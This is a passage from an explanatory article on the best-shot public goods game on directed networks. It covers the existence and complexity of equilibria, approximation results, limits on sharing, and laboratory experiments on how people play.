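2. Pick a member and divide the group into those an even number of steps away and those an odd number of steps away. Nobody can belong to both halves, because that would create an odd cycle. So every arrow within the group goes from one half to the other.
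3. Let one half contribute. Each member of the other half has a supplier in the group, who must be in the contributing half, so they free ride.
4. Let everyone outside the group who benefits from these contributors free ride too. Remove all the players who now have a role, and repeat.

If all cycles are odd, there can't be two different equilibria. Suppose there were two, X and Y, and take a player who contributes in X but not in Y. This player must have a supplier who contributes in Y but not in X. By the same argument, that supplier has a supplier who contributes in X but not in Y. If we continue from supplier to supplier, we must eventually return to a player we have already met. The players on this route alternate between the two kinds, so the cycle is even, which contradicts the assumption.

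These results can fail in infinite networks. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) describes an example due to Yablo, in which players 0, 1, 2 and so on each benefit from everyone with a higher number. If player i contributed, nobody after i could. But then player i + 1 would have no contributing supplier and would have to contribute, which is a contradiction. So nobody can contribute, but if nobody does, player 0 has to. The network therefore has no equilibrium, even though it has no cycles. Richardson's theorem still holds in infinite networks if each player has finitely many suppliers.

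A network with an odd cycle can still have an equilibrium if it has other links. If P and Q in the ring of three follow each other, P can contribute alone, because both Q and R benefit from P. A theorem by Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara guarantees a kernel if every odd cycle has at least two extra arrows between its members that point to consecutive players on the cycle. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (Langlois and Meunier, 2025) extends this theorem. Conditions like these are sufficient but not necessary. The ring in which only P and Q follow each other has an equilibrium, although it doesn't meet the condition of Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara.

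### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

No known easy-to-check condition determines whether a network has a pure equilibrium. Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that deciding whether a network has a kernel is NP-complete, and Papadimitriou and Peng gave a new proof for the best-shot game in 2021. When links are mutual, an equilibrium always exists, and only finding one with the fewest contributors is hard.

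A simplified version of their proof uses the kind of logic puzzle described in the previous section. Two players represent each statement. They supply each other and have no other suppliers, so exactly one of them contributes, and which one does determines whether the statement is true or false. Three players in a one-way ring represent each condition. One of the three also benefits from the players who stand for the ways of meeting that condition, such as "B is false".

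If at least one of those players contributes, the ring member with the extra suppliers free rides. The player who relies on this member then contributes and the third member free rides, so the ring has an equilibrium. If none of them contributes, the ring has no equilibrium. The whole network therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Papadimitriou and Peng's version adds intermediate players, so that the result holds even if no player has more than three suppliers or supplies more than three others.

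They also determined which other rules make the problem hard on directed networks. The problem is easy if players never contribute unless someone else does, if they always contribute, or if they contribute when an even number of suppliers do. It is NP-complete for every other rule in the family they study, in which all players have the same costs and benefits and no ties occur. This includes the rule that players contribute if at most one neighbour does, although an equilibrium always exists under that rule when links are mutual.

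Large random networks are more encouraging. Suppose each possible arrow between n players is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of equilibria with k contributors is the number of ways to choose k players, multiplied by

(1 − p)^(k(k−1)) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)^(n−k).

The first factor is the probability that no chosen player benefits from another, and the second is the probability that everyone else benefits from at least one of them. If p is ½, the average number of equilibria per network is about 1.9 for 10 players, 5.7 for 100 and 25 for 1,000. Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega proved in 1990 that for any fixed p, the probability of at least one equilibrium tends to 1 as n grows. The rising average alone doesn't prove this, because a few networks could have most of the equilibria.

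With a fixed p, players in larger networks have more suppliers, which is not very realistic. If each player instead has one supplier on average, about 1.8 per cent of large networks contain an odd ring whose members have no suppliers outside it, and these networks have no equilibrium.

### Making links mutual

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, use kernels to study Bramoullé and Kranton's game, where players can contribute any amount. The kernels there correspond to the specialized equilibria. (The ring of three does have an equilibrium in that game, in which each player gives half of the full amount, but it isn't stable.)

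They show that turning a one-way link into a mutual one never destroys a specialized equilibrium. The same is true of pure equilibria in the best-shot game. No two contributors have a link between them in either direction, so adding the reverse of an existing link can't let one contributor benefit from another. Free riders keep the suppliers they already had. But a new link between previously unlinked players can connect two contributors, and one of them then stops contributing.

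Each equilibrium on a one-way network is therefore also an equilibrium when all links are mutual. So we can find the river's equilibria by checking, for each of the valley's three equilibria, whether every free rider has a contributor immediately upstream. Only the one in which A and C build passes this test.

Huang and colleagues conclude that encouraging reciprocity is "unambiguously welfare-enhancing". I think this is too strong, because mutual links can also create worse equilibria. Suppose nine players benefit from a hub, which benefits from none of them. The hub has to contribute, so in the only equilibrium it contributes and the others don't. If the links become mutual, the network is the ten-player star from earlier, which also has a much worse equilibrium in which the nine leaves contribute and the hub doesn't.

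The conclusion is also doubtful in the game they study. They use Bramoullé and Kranton's stability test. On a one-way star, the equilibrium in which the hub contributes passes this test, because the hub ignores what the leaves do. On a mutual star, as before, only the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute passes. With three leaves and the earlier benefit function, reciprocity would therefore lower the total payoff in the stable equilibrium from 7 to 6.46.

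### Eliminating players whose choice is clear

Huang and colleagues also extend the method for networks without cycles to all directed networks. In each round:

1. Players with no suppliers contribute.
2. Players who benefit from any of them free ride.
3. Remove both groups, then set aside anyone from whom no remaining player benefits. Their choices don't affect the others, so we can work them out at the end.

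The rounds continue until nothing changes. The original network has as many equilibria as the part that is left, or exactly one if nothing is left.

Here is an example with seven players.

| Player | Suppliers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | contributes in round 1 |
| B | A, C | free rides in round 1 |
| C | D | free rides in round 2 |
| D | B | contributes in round 2 |
| E | C, F | remains |
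| F | E | remains |
| G | E | set aside in round 1 |

B, C and D form an odd cycle, so Richardson's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. But B free rides on A, which leaves D without a supplier, so D has to contribute. After two rounds, only E and F are left. They have a mutual link, so exactly one of them contributes. If E does, G free rides and the contributors are A, D and E. If F does, G has to contribute, and the contributors are A, D, F and G.

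This method can't shrink a network where everyone has a supplier and supplies someone else. The ring of three is the simplest such network with no pure equilibrium. Elimination can make a problem considerably smaller, but the general problem remains NP-complete.

### Why mixed equilibria are hard to find

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. Finding such a mixed equilibrium may still take a very long time. Computer scientists use a class of problems called PPAD to describe this kind of difficulty.

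To see what belongs to PPAD, imagine a city of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. You start at a junction with a street out but none in. As you drive, you can never return to a junction you have passed, because you would need a second street into it. So the route must end somewhere. You can find the end easily in a small city. But if the city has 2^100 junctions, and you have only a formula that gives the streets at any junction you ask about, driving there may take far too long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

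PPAD consists of the problems that we can translate into a search of this kind. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, although assuming that none exists is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of the best-shot game on a directed network is PPAD-hard, even if nobody has more than three suppliers.

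The difficulty arises because directed best-shot networks can imitate computers. A player with two suppliers contributes exactly when neither of them does. This is how a NOR gate behaves, an electronic component from which engineers can build any logic circuit. A player with one supplier works like an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The ring of three is a loop of three inverters, which engineers use as an oscillator because it never settles.

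### Two kinds of approximate equilibrium

Since exact equilibria are hard to find, a natural alternative is to accept small errors. These errors have two common definitions. Setting v = 1 expresses them as shares of the good's value.

- In an ordinary ε-equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is at most ε below what their best reply would give.
- In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action that a player ever takes has an expected payoff at most ε below that of their best reply.

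Suppose c is 0.5 and a player with a contributing supplier still contributes 10 per cent of the time. The player's expected payoff is 0.95, and always free riding would give 1, so the ordinary error is 0.05. The well-supported error is 0.5, because contributing gives 0.5 less than free riding. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is always an ordinary one with the same ε, but the reverse is not always true.

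Do Dinh and Hollender (2024), in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, study the stricter, well-supported definition. Compared with their best reply, nobody can lose more than c if everyone contributes, or more than 1 − c if nobody does, so an error equal to the smaller of c and 1 − c is trivial to achieve. They prove that achieving any smaller constant error is PPAD-hard. At c = 0.5, earlier work implied hardness only for errors below 1/48, and their result raises this limit to 1/2.

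This is about as negative as a result of this kind can be, but it relies on players with many suppliers. The proof uses NOR gates and a second component with one input player and two output players. If the input player randomizes, at least one output player must not randomize. In Do Dinh and Hollender's construction at c = 0.5, one player inside this component needs 3 suppliers to rule out an error of 0.1, 23 for 0.4 and 460 for 0.49. They asked whether better approximations might be possible when each player has a limited number of links.

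*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) gives a method that finds a well-supported equilibrium with an error of about 0.118, instead of 0.5, when nobody has more than two suppliers and c is 0.5. If the good is worth 10, no town takes an action more than about 1.2 worse than its best reply.

The method first sorts players into those who contribute, those who free ride and those who remain unresolved, much as the elimination algorithm does. A contributor's suppliers, if any, all free ride, and each free rider has at least one supplier who contributes, so both groups are already playing exact best replies. Each unresolved player has at least one unresolved supplier and no supplier who is certain to contribute.

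All unresolved players then free ride with the same probability, a. If such a player has k unresolved suppliers, the probability that none of them contributes is a^k, so contributing yields a^k − c more than free riding. With at most two suppliers, this difference is either a − c or a² − c. The best a makes the two equally far from zero, so a + a² = 2c. At c = 0.5, a is about 0.618 and the differences are 0.118 and −0.118.

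For ordinary equilibria, the error falls to about 0.058, with the best a at about 0.597. The simplest alternative, having everyone toss a fair coin, guarantees an error of 0.25. An unresolved player is now wrong only some of the time, so their average loss is smaller than the difference between the two actions.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give formulas for any limit on the number of suppliers, which lead to the following errors at c = 0.5.

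| Most suppliers per player | Well-supported error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.224 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.141 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.146 |

When each player has one supplier, the result is exact because the unresolved players contribute with probability 1 − c, as in the ring of three. In the last row, the 0.5 is Do Dinh and Hollender's trivial error, and a fast method can't improve on it unless all of PPAD is easy. The ordinary error stays below 0.15 for any cost and any number of suppliers, but their result doesn't determine how much further a fast method could reduce it.

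### Limits on sharing

A streaming account may allow only a few extra users, and a car has a limited number of seats. Deligkas and colleagues add such a limit to the directed game. Each buyer can share with at most k of the players who could benefit, and chooses which ones. A player who doesn't buy goes without the good unless a buyer chooses them.

Limiting how many players a buyer can share with can create a pure equilibrium in a network that otherwise has none. Suppose P, Q and R form the usual ring, in which P benefits from Q, Q from R, and R from P. A fourth player, S, also benefits from P. Without a limit there is no pure equilibrium, because S has no effect on the ring. But if each buyer can share with only one other player, P can buy and choose S. R then has to buy and shares with Q, who free rides. P therefore still has to buy, and nobody wants to change. P would get the same payoff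 from choosing R, but that choice would restart the endless chain of replies.

Deligkas and colleagues show that when k is 1, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-complete in general, but it becomes easy if every player can reach every other along the arrows. When k is 2 or more, the problem is NP-complete even on networks that meet this condition.

Mixed equilibria show a similar divide. With k = 1, there is a fast method:

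1. Each player picks one person to share with in case they buy.
2. Anyone whom nobody has picked buys, and the person they picked free rides. Remove both players, and repeat this step as long as someone remains whom none of the remaining players has picked.
3. Only separate one-way rings are now left. Everyone on them buys with probability 1 − c.

When each player can supply at most k others, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any k of 2 or more. This follows from Do Dinh and Hollender's construction, in which each player supplies at most two others, so the limit has no effect there.

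Limits on sharing also cap how inefficient equilibria can be, measured by the number of buyers. In the example with the village U and the city X, the only equilibrium could have arbitrarily many times as many buyers as the optimum. With a limit of k, if there is any pure equilibrium, the best one has at most k + 1/(k + 1) times as many buyers as the optimum. The main reason is that the limit makes the optimum worse. Each purchase serves at most k + 1 people, so at least n/(k + 1) of the n players must buy. For the same reason, no equilibrium has more than k + 1 times as many buyers as the optimum, and Deligkas and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is exactly k + 1.

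They conjecture that the exact price of stability is k, and prove that it can't be lower. Suppose k is 2, and one player can supply two others, each of whom can supply two more. In the only equilibrium, the player at the top and the four at the bottom buy, although it would be enough for the top three to buy, so the ratio is 5/3. With two more levels it is 21/11, and it approaches 2 as the tree grows. The conjecture has been proved for k = 1, where the best pure equilibrium, if one exists, has no more buyers than the optimum.

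## How people play in experiments

In the laboratory, people who play the best-shot game on a small network usually come close to an equilibrium in which players with few neighbours contribute and better-connected players free ride. This equilibrium tends to have more contributors than necessary. When people can contribute any amount, they rarely reach an exact equilibrium.

### Moving in turn and moving together

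*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared public goods that depended on the sum of contributions, the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). In theory, free riding should be least common for the weakest-link good and most common for the best-shot good. The results strongly confirmed the theory when subjects moved one after another. When subjects chose at the same time, their behavior moved only part of the way towards the theoretical outcome.

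The order of moves matters because it determines who pays. Suppose two neighbouring towns each value a library at 10, whichever town builds it, and building costs 6. If one town decides first, it can decline to build, knowing that the other will then be better off building. The first town gets 10 and the second gets 4. If both decide at once, they may end up with two libraries or none.

When members of a single group choose simultaneously, the game is the volunteer's dilemma. In experiments, larger groups are usually no more likely to end up without a volunteer, although the mixed equilibrium predicts that they will be. Mistakes could explain the difference. If c is half of v, each person in a group of 50 volunteers with probability 1.4 per cent in equilibrium, and nobody volunteers 49 per cent of the time. If everyone volunteered at least 5 per cent of the time, through carelessness or generosity,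 the chance of no volunteer would be at most 8 per cent.

### Five players who can see the network

Charness and colleagues tested the best-shot game on networks of five players. The good was worth 100 and cost 50. In the version with full knowledge of the network, 40 students in Innsbruck played 40 rounds. Each student stayed in the same set of ten throughout. Every round, a computer divided each set into two new groups of five, drew one of three networks and assigned each player a position. Players saw the network and their own position before choosing, and learned afterwards what their neighbours had done.

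The three networks were:

- a path, A–B–C–D–E;
- a triangle network, which is the path with an extra link between B and D;
- a branched network, which is the triangle network without the link between C and D.

The table gives the share of rounds in which the player in each position contributed, with the number of neighbours in brackets.

| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 91% (1) | 15% (2) | 67% (2) | 17% (2) | 94% (1) |
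| Triangle | 95% (1) | 9% (3) | 68% (2) | 11% (3) | 91% (1) |
| Branched | 93% (1) | 5% (3) | 94% (1) | 18% (2) | 92% (1) |

On all three networks, play was closest to the equilibrium in which A, C and E contribute. About 88 per cent of individual choices matched it. All five players in a group matched it in 37 per cent of games in the first 20 rounds and 68 per cent in the last 20.

Each network also has at least one equilibrium with only two contributors, such as B and E. Such an equilibrium would give the group a total of 400 instead of 350, but subjects showed no sign of settling on it.

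Players in position C made 72 of the 199 departures from this equilibrium, more than players in any other position. On the triangle network, C did not contribute in 30 of 93 games, and B and D together contributed only 18 times. C therefore went without the good in at least 12 of the 93 games, or 13 per cent.

### Why three contributors and not two

Charness and colleagues suggest that subjects gave up some payoff for security. If A, C and E are expected to contribute on the triangle network but one of them doesn't, only that player goes without the good. If B and E are expected to contribute but B doesn't, A, B and C all go without it.

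They also point out that the equilibrium with A, C and E is stochastically stable in Boncinelli and Pin's model, because no equilibrium on these networks has more contributors. This explanation is weaker, because the selection result requires contributors to fail much more often than free riders contribute needlessly. In the experiment, players in positions A, C and E failed to contribute 12.4 per cent of the time, and players in positions B and D contributed 12.5 per cent of the time. When the two mistakes are equally common, every equilibrium is stochastically stable. The theory also describes the very long run in a fixed network, whereas these subjects changed groups and positions every round and favoured the same equilibrium from early on.

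A simpler possibility is that players reasoned inwards from the ends. A and E have only one neighbour to rely on, so they are the most likely to contribute. B and D can then free ride, which leaves C to contribute. This would explain why C contributed four times as often as B or D on the path, although all three have two neighbours. It would also explain why C took longest to learn. C's contribution rate on the path rose from 53 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 81 per cent in the second. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, mention another experiment by Ballester, Ponti and van der Leij in which subjects seemed to consider only the part of the network within two links of them, which for C is just far enough to include A and E.

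The drawings on the screen may also have helped. Charness and colleagues note that A, C and E formed a symmetric pattern in them.

### Players who know only how many neighbours they have

Another 80 students played the same game without seeing the network. They knew their own degree and the chance that the computer had drawn the triangle network, which was 20 per cent for half of them and 80 per cent for the others. The path and the branched network shared the remaining probability equally.

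The degree threshold depends on how likely the triangle network is. If it is unlikely, a player with two neighbours has a two-thirds chance that one of them has no other neighbour and therefore contributes. Free riding then has an expected payoff of 67, compared with 50 for contributing. If the triangle network is likely, the chance of having a contributing neighbour is only one third, even if everyone else with two neighbours contributes. Free riding then has an expected payoff of 33, so contributing is better.

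The next table compares these predictions with what subjects did. The last column shows how much a player would lose on average by making the wrong choice if everyone else played the equilibrium.

| Chance of triangle network | Neighbours | Prediction | Chose otherwise | Loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | contribute | 5% | 50 |
| 20% | 2 | free ride | 28% | 17 |
| 20% | 3 | free ride | 1% | 50 |
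| 80% | 1 | contribute | 7% | 36 |
| 80% | 2 | contribute | 40% | 17 |
| 80% | 3 | free ride | 10% | 50 |

Better-connected players contributed less in both versions. Players with two neighbours contributed 60 per cent of the time when the triangle network was likely and 28 per cent when it was unlikely. Choices matched the equilibrium 84 per cent of the time when the triangle network was likely and 88 per cent when it was unlikely. Most departures from equilibrium came from players with two neighbours, who had the least to lose, as one would expect if people make more mistakes when they lose less by them.

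If we assume that choices within a group were independent, we can also use the contribution rates to roughly estimate how many players went without the good.

| | Full knowledge | Degree only, triangle network unlikely | Degree only, triangle network likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who contributed | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Players unserved (estimate) | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Average payoff (estimate) | 64 | 63 | 63 |
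| Unserved in the equilibrium closest to play | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Average payoff in that equilibrium | 70 | 64 | 67 |

Players under-provided somewhat even when they could see the whole network, but much less than in a mixed equilibrium. If everyone randomized on a ring with the same costs, 35 per cent of players would be unserved. Payoffs with this information were about a fifth below the 80 per player of the best equilibrium. Seeing the network barely raised payoffs over the whole experiment, although it probably helped more in the later rounds, when groups coordinated better.

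### The same networks when players want to match

Charness and colleagues also had subjects play a game of strategic complements on these networks. An inactive player got 50, and an active one got 33.3 for each active neighbour, so being active earned more only with at least two active neighbours. On the path and the branched network, the only equilibrium is for nobody to be active, and 96 per cent of choices matched it. The triangle network has another equilibrium, in which B, C and D are all active and get 67 each. With full knowledge, they were active 74 per cent of the time.

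Here subjects mostly reached the efficient equilibrium, which they had not done in the best-shot game. This is probably because B, C and D all do better if all three are active and nobody does worse, whereas in the best-shot game B would lose 50 if play moved from the equilibrium with A, C and E to the one with B and E.

Uncertainty about the network also had different effects in the two games. When subjects knew only their degree and the triangle network was 95 per cent likely, the estimated share of players with two or three neighbours who were active fell to about 40 per cent by the last round, compared with about 70 per cent when they were certain of the network. In this game, a player who is active by mistake can lose 50, while B, C or D can gain at most 17. In the best-shot game, contributing always yields 50, so a contributor doesn't have to rely on others.

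### Contributions of any size

The 300 students in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment in Utrecht played Bramoullé and Kranton's game, in which neighbours' contributions add up. They played in groups of four, on all six connected networks of that size, and each could contribute any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A player whose neighbours contributed nothing earned the most by contributing 1. Groups and positions stayed fixed for 20 rounds on each network, and everyone saw all four contributions and payoffs after each round. The results in the table leave out the first five rounds.

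| Network | Decisions in an exact equilibrium | Decisions within 0.1 of one | Average payoff compared with the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.4% | 16.0% | −0.1% |
| Star | 4.7% | 5.8% | −16.0% |
| Ring with one diagonal | 2.3% | 3.3% | −14.2% |
| Kite (triangle with a tail) | 1.3% | 3.4% | −10.3% |
| Path | 0.5% | 2.1% | −13.1% |
| Ring | 0.4% | 1.8% | −19.6% |

Across all networks, only 2.4 per cent of decisions were part of an exact equilibrium, and payoffs were 12 per cent below those in the best equilibrium. Rosenkranz and Weitzel emphasize that equilibria occurred far more often than they would by chance. This is a weak standard, because a group's choices can combine in about 100 million ways and random choices would almost never produce an equilibrium.

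Exact equilibrium is also a demanding standard in this game because players lose little by narrowly missing it. A player with no contributing neighbour gets 13.93 by contributing 1 and 13.84 by contributing 0.9. In the best-shot game in Innsbruck, a player in that position would lose 50 by not contributing.

Groups stayed in the same exact equilibrium for three or more rounds only five times, four times on the star and once on the ring with a diagonal. In all five cases, each free rider had at least two neighbours who contributed the full amount, as Bramoullé and Kranton's stability test requires. But these cases covered only 27 rounds, under 1 per cent of the total, so the evidence for the test is thin. Huang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that specialized equilibria emerge more naturally than others. Results on the complete network give some support for this, since a single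 player provided the whole unit in 19 of the 30 rounds that ended in an exact equilibrium.

The effect of degree is much clearer. On the star, leaves contributed 0.56 on average and the hub 0.34. The hub had 2.02 units within reach and earned 66, while each leaf had 0.90 units within reach and earned 24. The leaves therefore had less than even a selfish player would want, while the hub had far more. The hub contributes nothing in the stable equilibrium, so its behaviour only partly matched the theory.

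Payoffs fell over time, especially on the denser networks. On the complete network, where every equilibrium gives an average of 41, payoffs started above 50 and ended below 35. The close match in the table therefore comes from averaging high early payoffs with low later ones. Contributions fell sharply in the last five rounds among players with more than one neighbour, but not among those with only one. This looks more like cooperation breaking down near the end than like players learning an equilibrium. Charness and colleagues' subjects changed groups every round, so they had less reason to cooperate in the hope that others would reciprocate.

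### Fairness and attitudes to risk

Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social preferences on networks* that concern for fairness can favour the outcome in which a hub free rides on its neighbours, even though the hub then earns much more than they do. Suppose the hub of a star is the only contributor and dislikes earning less than the leaves. In Bramoullé and Kranton's game, it can cut its contribution slightly while lowering its own payoff very little. The leaves make up the difference, the hub receives all of their additions, and it cuts further. If at least one leaf also dislikes inequality, the hub must earn more than the leaves in equilibrium.

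In one experiment, subjects could adjust their contributions continuously before the final payout. Groups whose members had compatible preferences, such as all disliking inequality, settled faster and reached the predicted equilibria more often. But payoffs were no more equal or efficient than the theory predicts for selfish players.

Rezaei and colleagues also object that the two earlier experiments were poorly suited to detecting the effects of fairness. Players in Innsbruck had only two actions, so they couldn't split the cost equally, and most theories predict the same outcome on star-like networks.

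When c is half of v, this kind of dislike of inequality can't rule out any equilibrium of the best-shot game, because the model assumes that people care less about the average payoff gap between themselves and their neighbours than about their own payoff. A contributor who stopped out of envy would give up 50 to close a gap of at most 50, and so would a free rider who contributed out of guilt. A dislike of inequality also doesn't explain why subjects favoured three contributors, since fairness on the Gini-based measure is slightly lower with three contributors (0.83) than with two (0.85).

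Attitudes to risk explain little either. Rosenkranz and Weitzel measured them with choices between lotteries and sure payments, and with a questionnaire on thrill-seeking. Neither measure was related to how much people contributed. Charness and colleagues also found almost no effect.

### When subjects choose their links

On a fixed network, a hub has no selfish reason to provide more when more people rely on it, but competition for links can create one. In *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2020) let subjects choose both their contributions and their links, in groups of different sizes. In some treatments, subjects also earned money for each person who linked to them. The efficient outcome was a star with a generous hub.

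Payments for incoming links led players to contribute more to attract others, and this competition could produce the efficient star. Using two control treatments, van Leeuwen and colleagues rejected the explanation that hubs were generous simply because they cared about others. An earlier version of the study, *Superstars need Social Benefits*, also found that these payments helped groups converge to equilibrium networks.

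Chen, Lane and McDonald (2025), in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*, gave subjects different costs and different values for the good. As theory predicts, subjects formed networks with a core of providers and a periphery that linked to them. But they often produced more and formed more links than predicted, which sometimes made the outcome less efficient. Behaviour moved somewhat closer to equilibrium with repetition. Chen, Lane and McDonald suggest that the law of the few arises because different people sort themselves into different roles, whereas in Galeotti and Goyal's model it arises even among identical players.

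### How far the results reach

The best-shot results come from small samples. Forty people, in four separate sets of ten, made the 1,600 choices with full knowledge. All four sets favoured the equilibrium with A, C and E, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but the exact percentages could easily differ in another group of students.

The cost of contributing was also half the value throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to other costs. At this cost, a player loses as much by failing to contribute when needed as by contributing needlessly. If c were 90 per cent of v, a needless contribution would lose the player nine times as much as a failure to contribute, and people might make the two mistakes in different proportions.

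Five-player networks also limit how bad an equilibrium can be. Subjects accepted a total payoff one eighth below the best available. On a ten-player star with c at 90 per cent of v, the total payoff when the leaves contribute in equilibrium is almost four fifths below the best. People might try much harder to avoid that equilibrium. Charness and colleagues ran sessions with 20-player networks, but only for the game in which players want to match.

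The subjects were anonymous students who could not talk to or pay one another. Neighbouring towns can do both, so they could probably agree more easily on who should build a library, though they might also spend longer negotiating how to share the cost.

Charness and colleagues think it is very difficult to test network theories cleanly outside the laboratory, because many influences act at once and measurements are unreliable. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite Foster and Rosenzweig's 1995 study of farmers, who experimented less with a new technology when their neighbours experimented more. This supports strategic substitutes, but it doesn't show that one contributing neighbour is enough to make a farmer stop. Neither Charness and colleagues nor Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite a field test of the best-shot rule.
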